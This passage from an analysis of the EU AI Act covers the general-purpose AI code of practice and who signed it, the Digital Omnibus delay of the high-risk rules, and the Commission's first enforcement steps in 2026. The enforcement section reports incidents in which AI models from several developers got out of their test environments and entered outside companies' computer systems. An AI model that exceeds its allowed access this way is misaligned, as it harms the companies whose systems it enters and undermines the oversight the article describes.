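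The guidelines extended some help to companies that did not sign. Any developer that expected difficulties with a new model could tell the AI Office how and when it would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration to companies about to release their first model with systemic risk. It would also take into account that outside evaluators were still few and their methods inconsistent. It did not ask providers to retrain models already on the market, or make them unlearn data, where this was impossible or disproportionately costly.

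### Who signed the code

The largest developers waited for the text of the code of practice before deciding whether to sign. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI had not committed a day after publication. Mistral and OpenAI soon announced that they would sign. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it was "likely" that his company would too, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google signed with reservations. Its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

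On 18 July, Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). He said this would "throttle" the development and release of advanced models in Europe. The Commission denied that the code imposed any obligation beyond the Act. Kaplan's objection had some merit for measures such as outside evaluators, but developers don't have to follow a measure in the code if they can show another adequate way to comply.

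His complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept as a reason for not signing. Lawyers at the firm William Fry thought the final code left key questions open for companies that did not sign, according to a summary of their analysis in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The Commission expects such a company to report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them point by point with the code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code, and it may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out. Even a company that never meant to sign could use the final text to make the comparison, so the delay affected it too.

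xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright part went too far. It has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi had warned that the code could lose its purpose if all the main developers picked the chapters they liked. In the end xAI was the only one to do so.

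Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies on the first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025. By April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories, and by September the Commission listed 21. Eight names had gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission gave no reason on the page. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and some of the eight may never have provided general-purpose models. No large developer left, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were all still on the list. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not.

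Mistral and Black Forest Labs had both joined the appeals for a pause, but they signed the finished code. They may have signed because it was the easiest way to comply once the appeals had failed, so their signatures do not prove that their earlier complaints were insincere. But the signatures show that two of the European developers most directly affected considered the code workable.

### What applied on 2 August 2025

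The duties applied in full, but the Commission could not enforce them in the first year. It could not order a provider to change a model or withdraw it from the market, or impose fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission wrote in the guidelines that this lack of enforcement "does not put into question" that the duties applied.

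Some rules applied immediately. A developer that was already training or planning a new model with systemic risk had to notify the Commission within two weeks, by 16 August 2025. From the first day, the Commission could also classify models as having systemic risk and reject providers' objections. Providers had to publish the training summary with each new model.

Bertuzzi expected the Commission to use the year to prepare cases. He thought it could send developers requests for information from September 2025 and open full investigations as soon as its powers began. Under the guidelines, published a few days after his interview, the power to make formal requests for information started only in August 2026. Until then, a developer could refuse to answer without risking a fine. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI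 and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The guidelines also suggest that the Commission did not plan to fine providers for first-year breaches they had fixed by 2 August 2026. It announced that it would fine providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". A developer that released a model without a training summary in October 2025 and published one the following June would have broken the law, but would have had little reason to expect a fine. The guidelines are not binding law, so they do not settle whether the Commission could still have fined such a developer.

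The duties therefore applied on time, but for the first year companies faced no fines for ignoring them, as the Act already provided. The promise of good faith was new, and it was generous for a code that was ten weeks late, since signatories had a year to put it into practice.

The year without enforcement ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers over AI models, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Two days earlier, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) described OpenAI's account of how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code, which OpenAI had signed a year before. The company may have followed the code all along without explaining this in public, but the timing suggests that the enforcement date mattered more to it than the application date.

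## Why did the Digital Omnibus postpone the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose AI rules?

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and national authorities they depended on were late. By November 2025, when the Commission proposed the amendment, the rules for general-purpose AI models no longer had this problem. The code of practice was finished, the AI Office was in place to supervise developers, and the duties had applied for more than three months. Meta still asked lawmakers to postpone the model rules too, but they did not.

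### The proposal of 19 November 2025

Meta used the Commission's autumn consultation to ask for a pause of the whole AI Act, but governments were focusing on the high-risk rules. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany called for a twelve-month delay to those rules only.

The next day the Commission proposed a delay of uncertain length. The start of the high-risk rules would depend on when the Commission adopted a decision confirming that standards and other support for companies were available. "Stand-alone" systems, such as software that sorts CVs, would have to comply six months after the decision, and AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, twelve months after it. If the decision came late or never came, the rules would apply anyway, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

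If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 February 2027, a CV-sorting tool would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, and the AI in a medical device from 1 February 2028. A declaration in September 2027 would have made no difference to either, because the final dates would have come first.

In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) wrote that the high-risk rules ran into trouble because the standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards and many member states had not designated the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council gave the same two reasons in recital 40 of the final Regulation, and said these delays could raise the cost of compliance so much that the original date was no longer justified.

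Laura Caroli, who had co-written the July defence of the August 2025 date, thought the missing national authorities mattered more than the missing standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) pointed out that standards are voluntary and that a company can show compliance in other ways, while the Act cannot work without someone in each country to enforce it. She was right about the law, but a missing standard was still expensive for companies, because each had to work out for itself what a regulator would accept.

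Delays by governments could also stop a well-prepared company from selling its product. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body, which a member state must first designate. The final law partly solves this by letting bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 2026.

Caroli also criticised the procedure. The Commission could have proposed the new dates in a separate law, as it had done for sustainability reporting, and she thought the Parliament and the Council could have approved it within a couple of months. Instead, the Commission put the dates in the same bill as several contested changes. If the bill wasn't passed in time, the original rules would apply in August 2026 and lawmakers would suspend them a few months later, which would have been worse for companies than keeping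 the date or postponing it in good time.

The rights groups had demanded a full impact assessment in July. The Commission did not prepare one because it said its amendments were technical and left no real policy options to compare. Caroli accepted that there had been neither the time nor the data for a proper assessment. But she denied that all the amendments were technical, because some reopened compromises reached through long political negotiations. She also noticed that companies, which usually call for an impact assessment of every proposal, had not asked for one.

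### Why the lawmakers preferred fixed dates

Tying the high-risk rules to the standards meant that companies would not have to comply before they knew how. But, like Poland's June idea of a conditional delay, it also gave them a reason to stall the standards they help write. Caroli said that in their place she would stall them to get the latest possible dates.

Meta disliked the condition for a different reason. The company complained in its *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), draft amendments that Estonia's justice ministry registered on 18 December, that nobody could tell what would trigger the Commission's decision. The standards bodies planned to finish in the last quarter of 2026, so Meta guessed the rules would start to apply around August 2027. It wanted one fixed date for all high-risk systems, 2 August 2028.

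*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Council dropped the condition from its position of 13 March 2026, and that the Parliament's two responsible committees did the same five days later. Both chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. Companies therefore received delays of 16 and 12 months respectively, which they will keep even if the standards are ready early.

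Fixed dates removed the incentive to stall, but the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. The Commission's version had the same weakness, since its final dates did not depend on the standards either. In recital 40, the lawmakers asked the Commission to have the supporting material in place "in due time", but they did not make this a legal condition.

For some products, the effective delay will be much longer than 16 months. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as the company lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before that date. A company that first sells a system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for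 years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Many products will lose the exemption sooner because software changes often, but the postponement gave companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

Older general-purpose AI models have no such exemption and must meet their 2027 deadline even if their developers never change them.

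### From agreement on the dates to the final law

The Parliament adopted its full negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law. The Parliament and the Council already agreed on the new dates, but negotiations broke down on 28 April over whether AI in medical devices, toys, connected cars and machinery should be subject only to the existing laws for those products. The Parliament wanted this exemption, with support from industry groups, but most governments were unenthusiastic about one so broad, The Next Web (2026) reported. The two sides also disagreed about the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images, according to Table.Media.

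Both sides supported the postponement, but an argument about something else now put it at risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* explained that stand-alone high-risk systems might still have to comply by 2 August 2026. Caroli had described this danger in November.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Böcker and Strehlau (2026) in *Digital Regulation*. The deal removed only machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. For the other products, the Commission must identify by August 2027 where an existing law already protects people equally well, and may then limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements.

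The remaining votes were largely a formality because the Council had promised in a letter of 13 May to accept the agreed text if the Parliament did (resolution in European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, which was less support than the March position had received. The Council followed on 29 June, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

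The table compares the dates at each stage with those that Meta requested.

| Rule | Act of 2024 | Commission, November 2025 | Meta, December 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a decision on readiness, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
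| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 February 2028 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2028 | No change | No change | 2 August 2026 |

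Apart from the dates, the Parliament and the Council were often stricter than the Commission. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* observed that both wanted to reverse many of the Commission's simplifications. For instance, the Commission had proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Caroli expected a fight over this, because registration helped catch companies that wrongly claimed the exemption and required only nine pieces of basic information. The final law keeps the registration requirement but shortens the form.

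The lawmakers also restored companies' duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, which the Commission had wanted to replace with encouragement from governments. They added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Commission had proposed neither ban. So the lawmakers who postponed the high-risk rules were not trying to loosen the Act wherever they could.

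### What changed for general-purpose AI

The published Regulation does not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the fines in Article 101, the dates when those duties and fines start to apply, or the 10^25 threshold. But lawmakers amended several related rules, and some of the amendments affect the companies that have these duties.

The largest change, in the new Article 75, makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model if the same company, or another company in its group, developed both the system and the model. The Office was already the sole supervisor of the models themselves. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

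The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. A national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on the same model, as well as an employer that only uses the chatbot. National authorities also supervise some systems that would otherwise go to the AI Office, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts and policing.

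The amendment sets out the AI Office's powers over these systems. The Office can demand documents, enter business premises in the EU, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. If a company refuses an inspection, for example, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Until December 2027, the Office can use these powers mainly to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

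Developers also received a little more time to mark AI-generated content. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that others can detect that it is artificial. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a three-month grace period, but the dates are four months apart, and the Regulation's recital also gives four months. Providers had no extra time for systems released after 2 August. The duty applies to systems, such as chatbots and image generators, so the extension did not postpone any of a developer's obligations for the underlying model.

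A less prominent change allows developers of any AI model to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The 2024 Act had allowed this only for high-risk systems. Meta called the extension an improvement, while Caroli warned that it could lead to massive collection of protected data. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but the Parliament and the Council tightened this to strict necessity.

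The other change lets some model developers be fined for breaching a duty to the providers of high-risk systems. A company that supplies a model for use in such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. This duty is part of the postponed chapter, so it will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### Meta's attempt to include the model rules

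In the summary of its December 2025 amendments, Meta called for a pause of "the entire framework", including the rules for general-purpose AI models. But in its draft of Article 113, the chapter on these models still applied from 2 August 2025, and only Article 101 moved to 2 August 2028.

Under this wording, developers would still have had to meet every obligation in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission's powers to investigate them would have begun in August 2026, because Meta's text did not change that date. The Commission could have asked a developer for its safety documentation or told it to reduce a risk, but for two years it could not have fined one that refused.

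Meta may have chosen the narrower wording on purpose, since lawmakers would probably find it easier to postpone fines that had not yet started than to lift duties that had already applied for four months. But careless drafting is just as likely. The same paper gives three different end dates for the delay Meta wanted to Article 50's transparency rules: February 2027, February 2028 and August 2028.

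Meta also responded to the objection that the model rules lay outside the scope of the Commission's proposal. It argued that lawmakers may add amendments that do not alter a proposal's essential purpose, and cited a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, C-65/93 *Parliament v Council*. The judgment does not support this argument. The 1995 case concerned a regulation on tariff preferences for developing countries, which the Council had adopted without waiting for the Parliament's opinion. The Court rejected the Parliament's complaint because the Parliament had failed to cooperate when the matter was urgent.

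Meta may have confused this case with C-65/90, an earlier dispute between the same institutions. There the Court held that the Council must consult the Parliament again if it substantially changes a text. That ruling is closer to Meta's point, but it concerns the Parliament's right to be heard and does not settle how far the Parliament and the Council may go when they amend a proposal together.

Meta's conclusion was still probably right. The Commission had already opened the timetable in Article 113 to amendment, and changing one more date would have been a modest addition. Lawmakers added two new bans to the same bill, so they could have moved the date for fines if enough of them had wanted to.

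Meta tried again in the spring. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a two-page paper, asks for a pause of the full framework, including the general-purpose AI rules, until at least August 2028 so that the EU can carry out a "competitiveness-driven review". It has no named author, but Lobbyregister's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2026), an entry in the German lobby register, shows that Meta's German subsidiary filed it and sent it to the digital ministry on 26 March. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position the same day. The Council had already settled its own, and Niestadt's summary of the two positions lists no change to the duties for general-purpose AI models. Germany would therefore have had to persuade both institutions to accept a pause that neither had asked for.

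Most of Meta's other requests also failed. The lawmakers kept separate dates for stand-alone and embedded systems, and they gave medium-sized companies a lower cap on fines, which Meta had opposed as unfair to larger companies. Meta also wanted regulators to have a legal duty to promote innovation. The Parliament's March text included a weaker duty to consider how their actions affect competitiveness, but the final law includes neither. Meta had more success on sexual deepfakes, where it had preferred the Parliament's wording, which exempted providers with effective safety measures. The final ban likewise exempts systems with adequate safeguards unless their purpose is to produce such images.

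### How critics of a delay responded

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which mattered most to the rights groups. The Next Web reported sustained criticism from researchers and civil society groups, who argued that the EU was weakening the Act before its core provisions had taken effect.

The European Disability Forum wrote a briefing for organisations of disabled people on how the changes could affect everyday life (EDF, 2026). It noted that the reform was taking place under pressure from technology companies and diplomats. Disabled people have particular reason to worry about the delay, because software that screens applicants for jobs or services can easily misjudge someone whose circumstances are unusual.

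Caroli reacted more mildly to the delay itself. She thought it odd to simplify a law that applied only in part, and asked whether the rules would still suit the technology two years later. But she presented a quick, separate change of dates as the safer course, and she most sharply criticized the provisions on sensitive data and registration. This is consistent with her argument in July 2025.

People who mainly feared the most advanced models had less to object to, because the Omnibus kept the general-purpose AI duties in place and gave the AI Office more powers. It also gave the Office a legal claim to "adequate resources", but the provision contains no number and remains subject to the EU's budget. The experts who wrote to von der Leyen in June 2025 had wanted a firm commitment to 200 staff.

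Some critics thought the Omnibus did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU had made cosmetic changes and given itself more time. Caroli, who wanted to protect the Act, had also concluded in November that most of the amendments would do little to ease companies' burden. If both are right, the postponement is the main relief for companies, which will face much the same requirements when it ends.

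### Why the outcome was split

The lawmakers said they postponed the high-risk rules because those rules were not ready, and this explanation fits the result well. The general-purpose AI rules had also lacked guidance in June 2025, but no longer did by November. The treatment of AI-generated content roughly follows the same pattern. In December, Meta reported that there was still no consensus on a code of practice for marking and labelling it, and providers of existing systems received some extra time. The lawmakers, however, justified this extra time by the need to adapt products without disrupting the market.

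Governments also had their own interest in delaying the high-risk rules, because many of them had failed to appoint their authorities on time and the delay gave them more time as well as the standards bodies. If missing standards had been the only concern, the lawmakers could have kept the Commission's condition and let the rules start as soon as the standards were available, but they chose the latest dates instead. Governments had no similar interest in delaying the general-purpose AI rules, which the Commission enforces.

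To postpone the general-purpose AI rules, the Commission would have had to propose suspending powers it was about to receive. It was asking for wider powers in the same bill, and had spent a year drawing up a code that most of the large developers had signed. Those developers had less reason than Meta to press for a delay, because they had already committed to the measures in the code.

Pressure from technology companies helps explain why the EU reopened the Act, but it doesn't explain well why the EU postponed some rules and not others. The largest American developers would have gained most directly from a delay to the general-purpose AI rules, yet those rules stayed on schedule. France and Germany, where Mistral and Black Forest Labs are based, had asked in November only for a delay to the high-risk rules.

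The high-risk delay also had to pass before 2 August 2026, so governments that wanted it had good reason not to endanger it by adding Meta's request for a pause. In comments on a draft that the Council of the EU collected from governments, Belgium supported the aim of a Spanish proposal for a new ban but warned that it should not hold up the rest of the Omnibus. A pause for model developers would have been far more controversial. Caroli had reported strong reactions to leaked drafts of the Omnibus from the liberal, socialist and green groups in the Parliament.

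## What has the Commission done with its powers since August 2026?

So far the Commission has used its powers over general-purpose AI models only to ask for information. It sent the first formal requests about three weeks after the powers began on 2 August 2026. By early December it had not announced any formal proceedings, model evaluation or fine.

### What the Commission can do

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over documents and other information to check the provider's compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider beforehand.

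Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the provider has to give them access. The Office may do this if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given it serious and substantiated concern, so it could not have sent a questionnaire in August and then ordered new safeguards without an evaluation.

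Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so smaller providers risk a larger share of their turnover, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

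The Commission can also fine a provider just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Without this power, a developer could hide a breach by withholding information.

The European Commission plans to use "technical compliance dialogues" with developers before resorting to fines, according to its help site for the Act. It held these talks throughout the first year and expected to intensify them after August, reserving its formal powers for cases where talks were not enough.

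In the first year, talks had not always been enough to get information from providers. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming, according to Bertuzzi (2026). The larger companies had more to lose by disclosing their data, and the Commission could not yet fine them for keeping it secret. These reasons probably explain their reluctance better than cost does.

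### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on Monday, 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). His date is consistent with an interview published on 26 August, in which Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

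She also wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, and the Commission confirmed them on 1 September, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. Accounts that date the requests to 29 August are probably using the date of her post.

A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests.

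The figure of 30 mostly reflects questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Some of these companies may have a valid reason, since a developer whose models all date from before August 2025 has until 2027 to comply. Even so, many developers appear to have done little about the easiest duty for outsiders to check, a year after it began to apply to new models.

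Only some developers of the most advanced models received the questions about safety. Virkkunen said that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others. She described four subjects:

- how the developer protects the model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal the model
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders
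- how it monitors the use of a model after release

These subjects closely follow Article 55 and the code's safety chapter. The question about outside evaluators is the most interesting, because the final code requires outside testing only in some cases. The Commission can now at least find out how often such testing happens.

The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Mätzler did not find them simple, but the word may also have a legal meaning. In EU competition law, a company cannot be fined for declining to answer a "simple" request, but it can be fined for declining to answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Euractiv described a similar process for AI developers, in which the Commission can send a second request if a developer does not answer the first, and then impose a fine if the developer ignores that too. The August letters therefore probably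 gave companies one more chance to cooperate before risking a fine for not answering.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen had told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI incidents, summarized the Euronews story in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). According to that summary, the Office wrote to the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission has not published any of the answers.

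These may have been the August requests or a second round, since Virkkunen listed much the same subjects both times. Euronews called this an investigation, but the Commission requests information before it decides whether to open a formal investigation. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk, and had not reported any findings.

### Pressure to enforce the rules

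AI models from several developers entered the computer systems of outside companies during tests in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such incidents in July, just before the Commission's powers began, and supporters of the Act used them to argue for strict enforcement.

By mid-July, before those disclosures, researchers and civil society representatives had already written to von der Leyen and Virkkunen asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. CERNAI lists Stuart Russell, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and several members of the European Parliament among the signatories. The Commission appears not to have replied publicly. Its preference for dialogue suggests that it did not intend to use every power at once.

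Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of incidents before making them public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

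The officials were in a better position to know, but Benifei's wider complaint soon gained support. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission admitted that OpenAI had failed to submit the report that the Act required on another incident in May. OpenAI had also promised to report serious incidents when it signed the code. The lapse occurred in the year without fines, so it is unclear whether the Commission can still punish it.

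In September Benifei told Soares that the AI Office already had the legal powers it needed, including the power to recall a dangerous model from the EU market. He wanted the Commission to give the office the political backing, staff and expertise to use those powers immediately. Risto Uuk, who with Laura Caroli had defended the August 2025 date, called the information requests a necessary first step but not enough on their own.

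Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out a weakness in the Commission's strongest power, which is to restrict or recall a model. The provider can reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the code, and perhaps restricting a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problem. This approach makes sense for developers that release new models every few months, because they may have stopped using a model by the time it is recalled.

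The incidents also revived calls for liability rules that go beyond the Act. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei discussed the gaps left by the Commission's withdrawal of the AI liability directive, which rights groups had complained about in July 2025. Fines go to the public purse, so a company harmed by someone else's model needs liability law to recover its losses.

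### Whether the rules cover testing

The main legal dispute is whether the Commission can act on what happens before a model is on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing, and that nobody can fairly say a company has put a model into service when the model accidentally leaves its test environment (Bot Mutiny).

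The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. In October, a Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. Hugging Face, one of the companies affected in the summer, has customers in the EU.

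The two statements are compatible if the duties apply throughout development but the Commission intends to punish a breach only when it has effects in Europe. The official's version is sensible policy, since a test that harms nobody matters little to the public, but it's harder to find in the text of the Act. The exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accident would not count. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He said the Act is a law about products, and its main concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

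The Commission has a stronger case when it asks about models already on sale in the EU. A developer must secure those models and evaluate them properly, and an accident with an unreleased model is a good reason to ask whether it does. The Commission's August questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring do not depend on whether Scannell's objection is right, although a fine for the incidents themselves probably would.

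### The staff and the reporting channels

Virkkunen told the Parliament earlier in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The figures of 40 and 36 may refer to different dates or to slightly different groups of people. Three days later, the Associated Press reported that the Office was hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*).

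If all 38 are additional to the 140, the Office has about 180 staff, not far below the 200 that the experts had asked for in June 2025. They had also wanted 100 people in the safety unit, which would have only about 80 even if every new recruit joined it. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office also has other work, which grew when the Digital Omnibus made it responsible for many AI systems as well as models.

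A small team can send questionnaires to 30 companies, but reading the answers closely takes longer, and evaluating an advanced model requires specialists whom the developers also want to hire. The shortage of staff may be one reason the Commission has not announced an evaluation, though four months is also a short time for such a case. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in Europe of the pace of enforcement and its resources.

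The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026 to advise on general-purpose AI models and how to evaluate them (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the Office's lead scientific adviser.

According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts warned Virkkunen at a meeting in October that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. Neither this warning nor the similar claim in the June 2025 letter came with published figures, but the Commission now has the power to demand them.

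The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum at the same time as the panel, eleven months after the rights groups complained that the forum did not exist. In November the forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as one of two co-chairs. Her organisation, CDT Europe, was one of the four that drafted the complaint (Uuk).

The AI Office has also opened three reporting channels, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes:

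- Anyone can use the complaint tool to report a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises.
- People who work with the provider of a model or system can report violations confidentially through the whistleblower tool.
- Companies that build on someone else's model can report the model's provider through a channel of their own.

The whistleblower tool could matter most for safety, because OpenAI's missing report showed that the Commission could not rely on developers to tell it everything. The channel for companies that build on other firms' models serves many of the businesses that asked for a pause in 2025. If a European software firm does not receive the documentation it is owed under Article 53, it can now complain to an authority that can fine the developer. The Commission has not published how many people or companies have used any of the channels.

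### What a pause would have removed

Since August, companies and governments do not appear to have renewed the public call to delay the general-purpose AI rules. The argument in Brussels has been about how far and how fast to enforce them. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a pause in AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea. Von der Leyen said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss it, but the Commission insisted that its existing rules were sufficient (Soares).

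The table compares actual events with two proposals for delay: the two-year pause that the EU AI Champions Initiative requested in July 2025, and Meta's December 2025 draft amendment to postpone only the fines for model developers, until August 2028.

| | Actual law | Two-year pause | Meta's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for new models | Since August 2025 | From August 2027 | Since August 2025 |
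| Formal requests for information | More than 30 companies since August 2026 | No duties to ask about until August 2027 | Possible since August 2026 |
| Evaluations and market restrictions | Possible since August 2026, none announced | From August 2027 | Possible since August 2026 |
| Fines | Possible since August 2026, none announced | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |

With a two-year pause, the Commission would have had no general-purpose AI rules to enforce in 2026. It could still have asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, but neither would have had to answer. They would probably have told it something, since both disclosed the incidents publicly on their own initiative. OpenAI's failure to report the May incident would at most have broken a voluntary commitment, and the developers that had not published a training summary would not have been required to.

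Under Meta's draft, the Commission could have sent the same letters on the same day, but a developer that ignored them would have risked no fine until August 2028. Large developers also risked no fine in March 2026, when the AI Office found them hesitant.

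## Did the defenders of the schedule change the outcome?

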